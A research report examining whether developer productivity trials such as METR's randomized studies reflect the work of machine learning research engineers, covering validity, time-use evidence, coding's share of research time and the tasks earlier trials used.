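# How representative developer trial tasks are of machine learning research engineering

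## What would make a trial task representative of machine learning research engineering?

A developer trial randomly assigns AI tools to some software developers, or to some of their tasks, to measure how much the tools change the time the work takes. The results also serve as evidence of how much AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI systems. The research organization Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR, 2025) called tracking this acceleration a top priority and thought its trial method promising as an early warning that AI was starting to automate AI research and development (R&D). In a later update, METR (2026) described the effect of AI tools on developer productivity as "an important input to AI R&D acceleration".

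The developers in METR's trials maintain open-source software. Machine learning (ML) research engineers do much of the work of building frontier models, and their daily tasks are rather different. This difference matters only if AI tools help one group notably more than the other, in which case even a sound trial can mislead people about AI research.

### How a developer trial works

A developer in a trial might list ten tasks, such as fixing a crash, adding an export button and speeding up a slow test. Once the list is complete, a coin flip for each task decides whether she may use AI tools on it. Researchers call the condition that forbids AI the no-AI condition. If five tasks are assigned to each condition, she might average 90 minutes per task with AI and 100 without. The time ratio is the time with AI divided by the time without, here 90/100 = 0.90, so the tasks took 10% less time with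 AI. A ratio of 1 would mean the tools made no difference, and 1.25 would mean tasks took 25% longer with AI.

Ten tasks from one person would prove very little, since a single stubborn bug in either group could change the ratio substantially. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, which used the same design with 246 tasks. Developers listed real issues from their own projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then assigned each issue to the AI or no-AI group. For issues in the AI group, developers could use any tool they liked, or none if they didn't expect it to help. For the others, they could use search engines but not generative AI. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.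 Because AI use was optional in the AI group, the ratio measures the effect of having the tools available, which is a little different from the effect of using them.

METR also used the forecasts to calculate the slowdown. The issues in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, so simply dividing the average times would have given a ratio of 1.34. A regression that adjusted for forecast difficulty reduced it to 1.19, which is METR's widely quoted 19% slowdown.

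Timing developers on tasks they listed in advance is much harder than counting their output, but AI is less likely to distort the result. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can lead people to write longer code that does the same thing, or to split one change into several. Either would raise a count of lines or of pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague reviews before they go into the project) with no extra work done. Listing the tasks before the coin flip prevents most of this inflation.

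### What machine learning research engineers do

An ML research engineer writes, runs and debugs the code and systems used to train and study machine learning models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, advertises for engineers who will debug everything from hardware errors and networking to the behaviour of a model in training. Another of its advertisements lists a typical project as comparing the compute efficiency of two variants of the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models.

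Much of this work centers on training runs. A training run adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to fit data, and it can last minutes or months. Large models need distributed training, in which many processors train one model at once and have to exchange data and stay synchronized. Experiment infrastructure is the code that launches, configures, tracks and evaluates training runs and other experiments. Once they have results, engineers do exploratory analysis, examining data or results in an open-ended way to decide what to believe or try next.

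### What the coin flip settles

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) defines a trial result as internally valid if it holds for the sample studied, and externally valid if it also holds for a broader population. Randomization ensures only internal validity.

In the ten-task example, the coin flip is unrelated to how hard a task is or how keen the developer is on AI. Over enough tasks, the tools are therefore the only systematic difference between the two sides, so they must explain any large difference in time.

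Even this holds only if the two groups of tasks stay as they were randomly assigned. In METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to the no-AI group, and METR reports that one developer finished none of them. Others ran several AI agents at once and had trouble reporting how long each task took. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials of this kind, adds other threats, including participants secretly using AI and models being updated mid-study. These problems affect the comparison itself, so they would matter even if every participant were an ML research engineer.

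Random assignment does not ensure external validity, because it has no influence over which people and tasks enter a trial. Medical researchers have long faced this problem. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review for physicians, explains that a trial enrols whichever patients happen to come to the clinic and meet its entry criteria. Random assignment gives a fair comparison between treatments among those patients. Estimating the effects in the wider patient population would take random sampling, which is close to impossible in practice, so doctors rely on extra assumptions about how widely the results apply.

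Randomized experiments can be unrepresentative partly because people must consent to take part, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse (Athey and Imbens, 2016, *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*). The tasks in developer trials can be selected in a similar way. When METR surveyed the developers in its second trial, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Randomization cannot correct for this, because those tasks never entered the trial. METR concluded that its estimate probably understates how much AI speeds these developers up.

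Non-experimental results do not automatically carry over to new contexts either, so this limitation is not a case against trials. Athey and Imbens quote the economist Angus Deaton, a prominent sceptic about the special status of randomized experiments, granting this point. Researchers do disagree about whether internal or external validity should come first. Shadish, Cook and Campbell, in the classic text on the subject, hold that a causal study without internal validity has little value, while a few researchers, including Manski, do not give it priority. The dispute matters here because a reader who wants to know about ML research engineers may have to choose between a well-controlled trial on other developers and less rigorous evidence on ML research engineers themselves, and neither is obviously the better guide.

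### Task, person and setting

The 2026 guidelines describe external validity in terms of whom a finding applies to, for which tasks and in which settings. A trial can therefore match ML research engineering, or fail to, in its participants, tasks and settings.

A trial task may be of the same type as ML work (both might be bug fixes, say) and still differ in length or in how clear it is when the task is finished. In METR's first trial, the experimenters asked developers to break larger issues into pieces of two hours or less where they could, and one participant described the result as the usual work "sampled from the small end". The trial did not include reviewing other people's code or discussing designs. Becker and colleagues could not tell which way this selection of work biased their result. Smaller, clearer issues should suit AI tools, but they also suit experts, who then need less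 help.

Trials that fix their tasks in advance will also tend to leave out exploratory analysis, even if they recruit only ML research engineers. Someone has to write a task down before it can be randomly assigned, and the comparison works best when two people would agree on what counts as done. A bug report easily meets that standard, but "Find out why the new model is worse at arithmetic" meets it less clearly, since the engineer may stop after an hour with a hunch or after a week with an answer.

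How representative a trial is depends partly on its participants' general skill, familiarity with the particular code, and practice with AI tools. The participants in METR's first trial had worked on their projects for five years on average and had made about 1,500 commits (saved changes) to them. AI slowed them down more on issues where they rated themselves as experienced with that type of task, and on issues where they could work mostly from memory. Becker and colleagues call the evidence moderate and warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups. Still, it fits the developers' reports that AI helped most with things they had not done before. An ML research engineer may be closer to that situation when writing a loader for an unfamiliar dataset, but would be closer to the trial's participants when working on a training system she has looked after for years.

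The setting is everything around the person and the task. The codebase, the hardware, how long feedback takes, and the quality bar all seem likely to matter. The projects in METR's first trial were about ten years old on average and contained over a million lines of code, and their maintainers held contributions to very high standards. Developers told the experimenters that AI did worse in large and complex code. A strict quality bar also makes tasks take longer, because a developer has to keep working until the reviewer is satisfied. Code that only has to run correctly once, for one experiment, may not have to pass such a review.

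The two kinds of work differ more sharply in feedback time. After fixing an ordinary bug, a developer can often run the tests and learn within minutes whether the fix worked. In machine learning research, experiments can take much longer to run. AI researchers interviewed by Forethought, a research organization, for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named this run time as a potential bottleneck, along with limited computing power for large experiments. The time ratio therefore depends on whether it includes run time. Suppose an experiment takes one hour of coding and then a ten-hour training run, and AI halves the coding time. The ratio is 0.50 for the engineer's working time but about 0.95 for the time from start to result, which falls from 11 hours to 10.5. METR's first trial counted the time developers spent working on an issue, so its ratio doesn't show how the time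 to a result would change.

### When a mismatch matters

A difference between a trial and ML research engineering matters only if the effect of AI varies with it. Suppose a trial used JavaScript, while ML research engineers write Python. If AI tools cut task time by the same fraction in both languages, the mismatch wouldn't matter. Athey and Imbens trace most worries about external validity to treatment effects that differ between units or places. Epidemiologists call a trait with which an effect varies an effect modifier. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* requires researchers to measure and adjust for every effect modifier on which two populations differ before carrying a relative effect from one to the other.

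A trial that measures the relative change in completion time can use shorter tasks than research engineering involves, as long as AI changes the time by the same proportion on long and short tasks. For example, debugging a training run might take ten times as long as fixing an ordinary bug. If AI cuts both times by a tenth, the time ratio is 0.90 in each case, so the trial's figure transfers even though the hours saved differ tenfold.

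Treatment effects are sometimes similar across settings. Athey and Imbens cite an analysis of seven randomized microfinance experiments that found remarkable consistency between them. There is less reason to expect this for developers. Becker and colleagues saw signs that the effect varied within their own trial, and they say their results are compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

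If the effect varies by type of task, then the average that a trial produces depends on its task mix, the share of working time that goes to each type. Suppose AI tools halve the time for plotting scripts and do nothing for the debugging of training runs. A trial in which developers listed almost nothing but scripts will find a time ratio near 0.50, and a trial full of debugging will find one near 1. Both trials were properly randomized, and both results are correct for the tasks on the list. But an ML research engineer can't use either result to predict the effect on her own work until she knows how her week divides between the two types. Real weeks include far more than two. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has drawn up a first taxonomy of AI R&D work with more than sixty tasks, and its staff rated how far current AI automates each one.

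Athey and Imbens describe two ways of dealing with effects that vary. Researchers can run trials in several settings and see whether the results agree, or they can reweight one trial so that its mix of cases matches the one they care about. For ML research engineering, reweighting requires a time ratio for each type of task and a reasonable estimate of how much of an engineer's time each type takes. It cannot account for a type of task that no developer put on a trial's list, because the trial has no ratio for it.

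## What do machine learning research engineers spend their time on?

Writing and fixing code probably takes roughly half of an ML research engineer's working time, but nobody seems to have published a breakdown based on watching these engineers work. The evidence consists of interviews from 2024, surveys and tool logs from 2025 and 2026, and one academic's record of a single project. It identifies the activities fairly well but is a poor guide to how long each takes.

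### What eight researchers told Epoch AI

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports on hour-long interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industry laboratories, two worked on open-source efforts, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD. Four had helped develop large language models, but only three of those had focused on training them, so the group closest to frontier research engineering was very small.

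The interviewees described research as a loop in which a researcher forms a hypothesis, designs an experiment, runs it and analyses the results, which usually suggest another hypothesis. Owen counts most coding as part of designing the experiment. This coding includes building a first working version, making existing code faster or able to run at larger scale, and debugging. Running the experiment includes allocating computing power, submitting jobs and monitoring them. Outside the loop, researchers talk to colleagues and read papers or other people's code.

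The stages often overlap. A researcher coding a prototype may get a strange result, guess at the cause and run a small experiment to test the guess, all before the main experiment has started. This makes it hard to measure how many hours any one stage takes.

All eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming, although the more senior ones did less of it because they had moved towards managing others. Planning seemed to take little separate time, but six of the eight stressed its importance, since a badly chosen topic can waste a whole project.

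They disagreed more about the amounts of time involved. Owen asked them to imagine an AI system that could carry out a well-defined experiment by itself, such as adding sparse attention to an existing model and testing it. Attention is how a Transformer relates different parts of a text to each other, and sparse attention reduces the computation by skipping some of the comparisons. One participant said such a system would automate "60% of my time", and Owen places four others broadly on that side. Another said it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project", which was roughly the view of three people.

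Much of this gap may come from differences between their jobs. The participant who said 60% had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, so the example closely resembled that person's work. The one who expected to save hours or days didn't think the implementation was very complex, and was more concerned about code that runs without errors but produces wrong results.

Only one participant estimated the share of coding time spent debugging, putting it at about 70%. That estimate includes all the time after the code first fails to work, so counting only the search for a specific fault would probably give a lower number.

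Owen calls these estimates approximate and speculative, and suggests measuring time directly, for example through screen recording. The interviews are also from 2024, before AI agents could do much of the coding in a research project.

### Time-use data from 2025 and 2026

METR has collected some of the missing numbers but has not published them. Between February and April 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, 87 software engineers and 129 academics and PhD students. It mainly asked about AI's effect on the value of their work, but also asked how they divided their working time between activities and how much they used AI for each. METR reported the answers about value and left the time allocations for later because it had more data than it could analyse.

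Those allocations may be unreliable. METR checked the responses for signs of bad data, and by far the most common was that a respondent's minimum shares of working time for the various activities added up to at least 150%. The sample is also a concern, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. In its February 2026 update, METR listed time-use work among its research plans, so better data may follow.

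Evidence from inside a frontier laboratory is mostly about tool use. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. In the survey, 55% said they used Claude every day for debugging, 42% for understanding existing code and 37% for building new features. In the transcripts, the pre-training team, which helps to train Claude, used Claude Code mainly for new features (54.6% of its usage), much of it to run extra experiments. The post-training and alignment teams used it for visual interfaces more than other teams did, often to display their data.

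These percentages don't measure shares of working time. A transcript may record two minutes of work or a whole afternoon, and work that staff do without Claude barely appears in the logs. Anthropic's staff consistently said they didn't use Claude for high-level thinking, so the logs will understate how much of it they do. The logs are also biased in the other direction, because staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done without the tool.

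Job advertisements are a weak guide to how machine learning research engineers spend their time because they list duties without showing how long each takes. A duty that takes one afternoon a year can appear next to one that takes most mornings.

The closest thing to a timesheet is in *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026). A single academic spent about 80 hours over 10 days on a project that used AI agents to write and grade maths questions in the style of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Pipeline engineering and operations took about 42 hours (52.5%), which included building and testing the scripts that converted textbooks to text, matched questions to passages and generated new questions. Designing the evaluation and doing the statistics took 12 hours, acquiring and formatting data took 10, and framing the problem and checking quality took 8 each.

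A few dozen such logs from engineers at frontier laboratories would be very valuable, but this one can't substitute for them. The project involved no model training, so there were no long training runs to launch or rescue. AI agents wrote much of the code, so the 42 hours went largely to specifying, testing and troubleshooting. An also gives only approximate total hours for each category.

### One experiment from start to finish

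These categories are hard to separate. Suppose, for example, that an engineer wants to know whether sparse attention would make a model cheaper to run without making it noticeably worse. The hours in the table are hypothetical, but the steps follow what Owen's interviewees described. The final training runs take another 40 hours on the computing cluster, mostly while she does something else.

| Step | Main kind of work | Engineer's hours |
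|---|---|---|
| Choose the idea and plan the test | Judgement | 4 |
| Write the first version | Coding | 5 |
| Get it to work | Diagnosis, with some coding | 11 |
| Launch the runs and keep them going | Waiting, with some diagnosis | 4 |
| Interpret the results and decide what to do next | Judgement | 6 |

She starts by checking whether someone has already tried the idea. Then she designs a test that could change her mind. One of Owen's interviewees described setting up an experiment with two distinct possible outcomes, each favouring a different hypothesis. Here she might decide in advance to keep sparse attention if the model loses less than one point on a standard test, and to drop it if the loss is larger. This stage involves little typing, but a poor choice of test could waste the other 26 hours.

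Writing the first version is ordinary coding. Another interviewee liked to start with a very simple baseline and add complexity gradually. With that approach, the engineer would get the original model running, check that it reproduces its known score, and only then replace the attention code.

Now suppose the modified model runs but scores far below the original. The new code might be wrong, the saved parameters might have loaded incorrectly, or sparse attention might be a bad idea for this model. One interviewee who had a similar problem when loading a saved model from an external library tried it on one machine without parallelism, compared the result with what should happen, and then added complications one at a time. The engineer writes some code for each check and may wait for a short run, but most of her effort goes into deciding what to check. One participant expected a fairly complex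 training method to need about five rounds of debugging.

Once the code works, the engineer launches the full runs, which involves some administration. One interviewee kept a large spreadsheet of planned experiments and when each should run, and another had to make sure that errors or an unhealthy cluster didn't stop runs midway.

Good timings of human researchers at this stage are hard to find, but logs from AI agents suggest how much of an experiment can be spent waiting. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), where agents train models over repeated rounds, waiting and submitting work for grading took 76% to 91% of elapsed time across six runs on competition maths problems, and 69% to 92% on another benchmark. The three agents studied in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also spent most of their elapsed time on experiments and much less on ideas and writing. Agents write code much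 faster than people, so waiting probably takes up a smaller share of a human engineer's time.

How much working time a long run takes depends on how closely someone watches it. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes two AI agents given a 12-hour budget. Claude Opus monitored its experiments for nearly the whole period and read the logs before starting each new round. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, committed to one long script within the first hour and waited for it to finish. If engineers differ similarly, a 40-hour run might take four hours of one person's attention and fifteen of another's.

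Becker and colleagues counted only working time in their developer trial. Under that rule, idle waiting wouldn't add to the time for an ML task, but watching a run presumably would, so two engineers could correctly report quite different times for the same experiment.

After the runs, the sparse model is two points worse on average. The engineer's earlier rule was to drop the idea in this case, but she looks through the individual answers first. One of Owen's interviewees did this to find "holes", such as a subtask where one behaviour caused most of the errors. If almost the whole loss comes from very long documents, she may decide to use ordinary attention for those and sparse attention for everything else, then repeats the cycle. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes everyday research as largely a series of such decisions about what to do next.

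The benchmark *TasteVal* (2026) tries to separate this judgement from the coding. One AI system chooses experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes and runs the code. The first system has 40 hours of computing on a single GPU, the type of processor used for training, and its main challenge is to use that time well.

Human engineers may not be able to divide the work so neatly. One of Owen's participants argued that when you do something new, writing the code yourself is part of the research, because you see every decision you make and can revisit it when something goes wrong. In the example, an engineer who wrote the attention code herself might remember a shortcut she took with long inputs and suspect it as soon as she saw the scores. Delegating the code would have saved her most of the five hours of writing, but she might have spent longer on diagnosis. It's unclear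 how often this happens, and Owen's other participants were mostly more optimistic about handing over implementation.

### How large is coding's share?

The share of time that machine learning research engineers spend coding depends heavily on what counts as coding. In the example, writing the first version takes 5 of the engineer's 30 hours, or 17%. Including the time spent getting it to work raises the share to 53%, and adding launching and watching runs raises it to 67%. An estimate is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which of these activities it includes.

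The most explicit estimate, made by Thomas Kwa of METR in 2026, is that researchers spent 50% of their time coding before AI tools. He says this is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and that he has substantial uncertainty about it. Kwa counts thinking, writing, experiments and communication as non-coding work, though debugging an experiment could reasonably count as either.

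Kwa needed the figure to interpret Anthropic's claim that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output need not have grown as much. He used a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, which multiplies research output by the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of time. For simplicity, Kwa set the share at 50%, which gives a gain of the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. He says a more thorough analysis should vary the share. A share of 30% would give about 1.9 times, and 70% would give about 4.3 times.

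Kwa's calculations also show that the volume of code is a poor guide to how researchers spend their time now. When AI makes coding faster, researchers might spend less time on it because they finish sooner, or more because each hour achieves so much. An eightfold increase in code is compatible with researchers now spending anywhere from 3.5% to 95% of their time coding, depending on how easily extra code can substitute for other research work. Kwa considers the bottom of that range implausible and thinks it reasonable to assume a share above 17%. He adds that measuring how Anthropic's staff divide their time would help to narrow the range.

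Owen's interviews give some support to a figure near half. Six of the eight participants expected a large effect on their work if AI could carry out well-defined experiments or debug errors, and some expected it to automate half or more of their hours. But they were guessing how much work a hypothetical system could take over, not reporting how much time they spent coding. An's 52.5% is also close to Kwa's 50%, but it shouldn't count as confirmation because it describes someone who was already supervising AI agents.

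To estimate how much time AI saves on a fixed set of tasks, the right weights are the shares of time engineers spent on each activity before they had AI tools. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours without AI, 20 of them on coding, and AI tools then halve her coding time. The same work now takes 30 hours, a time ratio of 0.75. Coding now takes up 10 of those 30 hours, or 33%. Someone who combined that 33% with the halved coding time would calculate a ratio of about 0.83 and underestimate the time saved.

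Those shares of engineers' time are becoming difficult to observe. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that AI was collaborating on or leading more than 90% of its AI R&D work. The estimate, based on internal records such as Slack messages, describes AI's role in the work and does not include how staff divide their hours. If an engineer at such a company started keeping a timesheet today, it would mostly record work done with AI. Measuring how engineers worked before would require asking them to remember it or to work without AI for a while, which many developers in METR's second trial were unwilling to do.

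### Frontier laboratories, academic groups and product teams

The mix of work probably varies with the scale of the experiments. Only two of Owen's participants described running experiments as a substantial task in its own right, and both were directly involved in large-scale work. People who ran small experiments barely mentioned it. One participant said that much of their work was dealing with problems in large computing clusters and would never appear in a typical research paper. Papers and interviews with people who train small models are therefore poor guides to what engineers at frontier laboratories do.

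Frontier laboratories also seem to be changing fastest. One Anthropic employee estimated in 2025 that their job had shifted at least 70% from writing code to reviewing and revising it. In 2026 The Decoder reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at the company. If this is typical, engineers there may now spend more time reading code than writing it, and the 2024 interviews would be out of date for the engineers most relevant to this report.

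In an academic group, one person is more likely to do a whole project, as in An's log, where the same researcher framed the question, built the pipeline and did the statistics. That person may spend much more time on data and evaluation than an engineer on a large training team, where colleagues can specialise. METR's survey included enough academics and researchers to test this, if METR publishes the time allocations by group.

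Product ML teams, which adapt or train models for a company's own service, are the least documented of these groups. Owen recruited people who had published at leading research conferences or had similar experience, which would tend to exclude product engineers. Anthropic's survey covered both research and product teams but did not measure the working hours of either. Product engineers probably spend more time on data pipelines and on keeping a deployed model working, and less on open research questions. If so, their work may resemble the company tickets in developer trials more closely than frontier research engineering does, but this is only a plausible guess.

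## What tasks have developer trials given people to do?

Most developer trials other than METR's have used one of two kinds of task. In some, the experimenters wrote a coding exercise, gave it to every participant and timed them. In others, a company gave an AI tool to some of its developers, and the experimenters counted what everyone produced in their normal jobs. None of the exercises involved training a model. The company trials may have included some ML work, but their counts don't separate it from other work.

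Most of the results also come from older kinds of tools. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) sorts coding assistants into three generations: tools that complete code as a developer types, chat assistants that write larger pieces on request, and agents that take a whole task, run the code and revise it until the task is done. The trials that ran between 2022 and 2024 tested almost entirely the first two, whereas developers in METR's second trial sometimes had several agents running at once. The older time savings are therefore a poor guide to what tools do in 2026, although the older tasks still show what experimenters have thought worth timing.

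### Exercises with a fixed finish

In the best-known exercise, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked 95 freelancers hired through Upwork to write a "toy HTTP server engine" in JavaScript. The task is usually described as writing a web server, but the program didn't have to handle any network traffic. It only had to read the text of a request, like the one a browser sends when it wants a page, and return either the file, if it existed, or one of three error codes. Participants started from a skeleton codebase with twelve tests, which they could read but not change. They were timed from when they received their copy until their code first passed all twelve. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, so participants had little reason to polish their work.

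Peng and colleagues ran the trial in May and June 2022, just before the general release of GitHub Copilot, an early code-completion tool. Participants took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a time ratio of 0.44, which Peng and colleagues report as 55.8% faster. The 95% confidence interval for the time saving is 21% to 89%. The averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished. All four people who took longer than 300 minutes were in the group without Copilot, but the result held when Peng and colleagues excluded them.

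Google's researchers started from this exercise and tried to make it more like their own engineers' work. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers an existing code change of ten files and 474 lines, and asked them to turn it into a C++ service that logs messages from a fictional product. The engineers had to update build files, data structures and tests, and the task ended when all the tests passed. They hadn't seen the code before, so they had to search Google's codebase to learn how such services are normally built. After a pilot with eight engineers, the researchers expected the task to take between 30 minutes and two and a half hours.

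Engineers in this trial took an average of 96 minutes with Google's internal AI features from the summer of 2024 and 114 minutes without them. After adjusting for differences such as seniority and daily coding hours, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%, a time ratio of 0.79. The 95% interval for that ratio, converted from their log scale, runs from about 0.60 to 1.03, so it just includes 1, which would mean no effect.

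The two trials disagree less than their estimates of 56% and 21% suggest, since their intervals overlap for savings between 21% and 40%. Paradis and colleagues think the remaining gap more likely comes from the participants than from the tools, because the freelancers probably varied more in experience and skill. The tasks also differed, and one task per trial is too few to separate these explanations. Paradis and colleagues also acknowledge that real work at Google "often has no obvious nor definitive solution", whereas their exercise had to have one.

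Borg and colleagues deliberately made it less clear when the task was finished. In late 2024 their volunteers, nearly all professional developers, added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, some of them with AI assistants. A second group of 75 developers then extended those solutions without AI. Only the second stage used random assignment. It tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for the next person to change. In the first stage, developers used AI if they preferred working with it. Their median time was 30.7% shorter, but differences in habits and skills could explain some of that gap.

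The developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for those who inherited code written without AI. The difference could easily be due to chance, since its interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Borg and colleagues had only enough participants to detect a large effect, so the trial is weak evidence that AI-assisted code is as easy to maintain as other code.

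The volunteers' solutions had to pass a set of acceptance tests, but the instructions were vague about how much to improve the surrounding code. In 21 comments, participants said they couldn't tell when a solution was good enough to submit. One second-stage participant thought the code changes had probably taken less than five minutes. Another passed the tests after two to four hours, then spent eight to twelve more refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. Both were professional developers extending the same application. When participants can differ this much over when to stop, a trial needs a great many of them to detect a tool's effect. This is probably one reason experimenters prefer tasks with a fixed end point, even though such tasks leave out much of the judgement in research work.

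A trial by Shen and Tamkin, which Anthropic published in 2026, studied learning. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each engineer had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, working from a problem description, starter code and a short explanation of the concepts. This part resembled an online tutorial, and a quiz followed it. Engineers in the AI condition had an assistant beside the editor that could produce the correct code at any time.

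Even so, participants with the AI assistant finished only about two minutes sooner than those without it, in roughly 23 minutes instead of 25, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Screen recordings help explain why, since several participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. The four who gave it the whole task averaged 19.5 minutes, while four others who repeatedly asked it to debug or check their code averaged 31. These groups were tiny and not randomly assigned, but they suggest that how people use a tool can matter about as much as whether they have it.

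The AI group scored 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who wrote the code by hand, and the gap was widest on debugging questions. A trial that measures only task time would miss this difference. An engineer who must later work out why the code gives strange results may lose some of the time saved.

Two smaller experiments, which Borg and colleagues summarise, used even simpler tasks. At ANZ Bank, Chatterjee and colleagues gave around 100 people algorithmic problems in Python and found that those using Copilot took 42.3% less time. Weber and colleagues gave three short Python tasks to 24 participants, only nine of them professional developers, who worked with Copilot, a chat assistant or web search. Participants completed more requirements per minute with either AI tool than with web search.

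Most of these exercises gave people code or a library they had never seen, because everyone got the same task and few developers already know the same codebase well. This unfamiliarity probably raises the measured benefit of AI. In Borg and colleagues' trial, many participants struggled with modern Java tools, and several who had AI assistants said the assistants helped them learn the tools. METR's first trial, which found that AI slowed developers down, tested them on projects they knew well.

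### Ordinary work counted in pull requests

In the largest developer trial, participants did their usual work rather than artificial tasks. According to Borg and colleagues' summary, Cui and colleagues combined three randomized experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Over two to eight months, developers with access to Copilot completed 26% more tasks per week than those without, with larger gains among junior staff. Paradis and colleagues, who cite the same result, make clear that a "task" here means a pull request.

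Converting this figure into a time ratio requires that the hours spent on pull requests stay the same and that the pull requests themselves don't change. In that case, if developers produce 1.26 times as many pull requests, each one takes 1/1.26 = 0.79 of the time it used to, which happens to equal Google's estimate.

Suppose a developer spends 20 hours a week on pull requests and finishes five, at four hours each. With Copilot she finishes 6.3. If she still spends 20 hours, each takes just under 3.2 hours. But if Copilot also shortens her documentation work and she puts the spare hours into coding, she might now spend 25 hours on pull requests. Each would then still take almost exactly four hours, so the time ratio for pull requests would be about 1. She finishes more pull requests in both cases, but only in the first does each one take less time.

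The count can also understate a speedup. A developer who finishes her usual five pull requests in 15 hours and uses the five hours she saved to work on design has become much faster, but her count stays the same. METR's researchers warned that AI may also inflate the count by leading people to split their changes into more pull requests.

Unlike exercises, pull requests cover months of real work, including the awkward tasks that nobody would write into an experiment, and they give people time to learn the tool. Because the companies chose at random who got access, a persistent difference in output is good evidence that the tool had an effect. The count of pull requests shows that output rose, but it is much weaker evidence of why it rose or whether the extra work was good. Cui and colleagues' only measure of quality was the share of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program)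 that succeeded. That share fell at Accenture but didn't change across the three firms combined.

This measure would suit an ML research engineer particularly badly. She might spend a week finding out why a training run produces poor results and fix it with one changed line, for a count of one, or spend the week showing that an idea doesn't work and submit nothing, for a count of zero.

A much smaller trial shows how noisy these counts are over short periods. Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Dear Diary*, gave Copilot to engineers new to it at a large multinational software company, and asked a control group to avoid AI coding tools for three weeks. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft. They compared how each group's activity logs changed from the six weeks before the trial to the three weeks during it, a method called difference-in-differences that allows for the groups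 starting at different levels. They found no statistically significant difference in pull requests (a gap of 0.1, with a p-value of 0.9), the amount of code changed or the time spent in development software.

Participants also filled in a short diary every day, and the entries help explain why. Many in the Copilot group had little chance to code because of planning meetings, holidays or being on call to deal with faults. Among participants allowed to use AI, only 56% of diary entries mentioned using it. Butler and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers spent 21% of their time coding, and another study in which the figure was 18% even on a good day. A tool that affects only a fifth of the week is bound to have a small effect on the whole week.

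A quarter of the control group admitted to trying generative AI during the trial, and a quarter of the Copilot group never used it. Butler and colleagues excluded these people, which left 35 engineers with Copilot and 29 without and made the groups less balanced. They had tried to balance the groups by gender, for example, but ended up with ten women in one and three in the other. Their result is better read as a sign that the trial was too small and short to find an effect than as evidence that Copilot had none.

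The diaries also recorded what people were doing when AI didn't help, which the logs could not. One engineer wrote that the tools weren't very useful because they had spent the day debugging rather than writing new code. Another, also debugging, used Copilot to look up debugger commands and found it helpful. Published data of this kind on ML research engineers would be very useful, even without a control group.

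### A 2026 experiment with vaguer instructions

In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) at Stanford registered a much larger one-day experiment, which took place in early August 2026. They randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services firm and expected about 5,000 to turn up. Each participant had two blocks of three and a half hours, with seven programming tasks in each, or about half an hour per task. The tasks added features to a document-management application that the firm had never published, so the AI models couldn't have seen its code in training.

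Some participants had no AI, some had Copilot with only Claude Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models in the experiment, and some could also use the larger Sonnet and Opus. Sales and marketing staff who couldn't code also took part, but only in the two AI conditions, because asking them to program without AI seemed unfair.

The tests were hidden. After each submission, participants learned how many tests had passed but not which ones. This is a little like an ML engineer getting a poor evaluation score with no explanation, except that participants did not have to wait for a training run.

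In one block, participants received the requirements as a formal specification. In the other, they had to work out what the software should do from the transcript of an interview with a non-technical colleague. Bennett and colleagues predicted that AI would help less in the interview version. This directly tests whether the benefit of AI depends on how clearly the task is defined, which matters a great deal for research work. Still, both versions contained everything needed to pass every test, whereas an engineer trying to find out why a new model is worse at arithmetic has no transcript containing the answer.

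Two choices will limit what the results can show about task time. The main outcome is the share of available points earned in a block, so a higher score could reflect faster or more accurate work. Bennett and colleagues also removed any task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt when given the formal specification. This makes sense for learning what people add to AI, but it leaves out the tasks where AI would probably save the most time. The registry entry, last updated on 10 August 2026, lists no results.

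### The tasks side by side

The table puts the trials together. For the two company trials, the last three columns depend on what each developer's job happened to involve.

| Trial | Task | Length | Participants | What counted as done | Tools | Result | Training run? | Special hardware? | Open-ended judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
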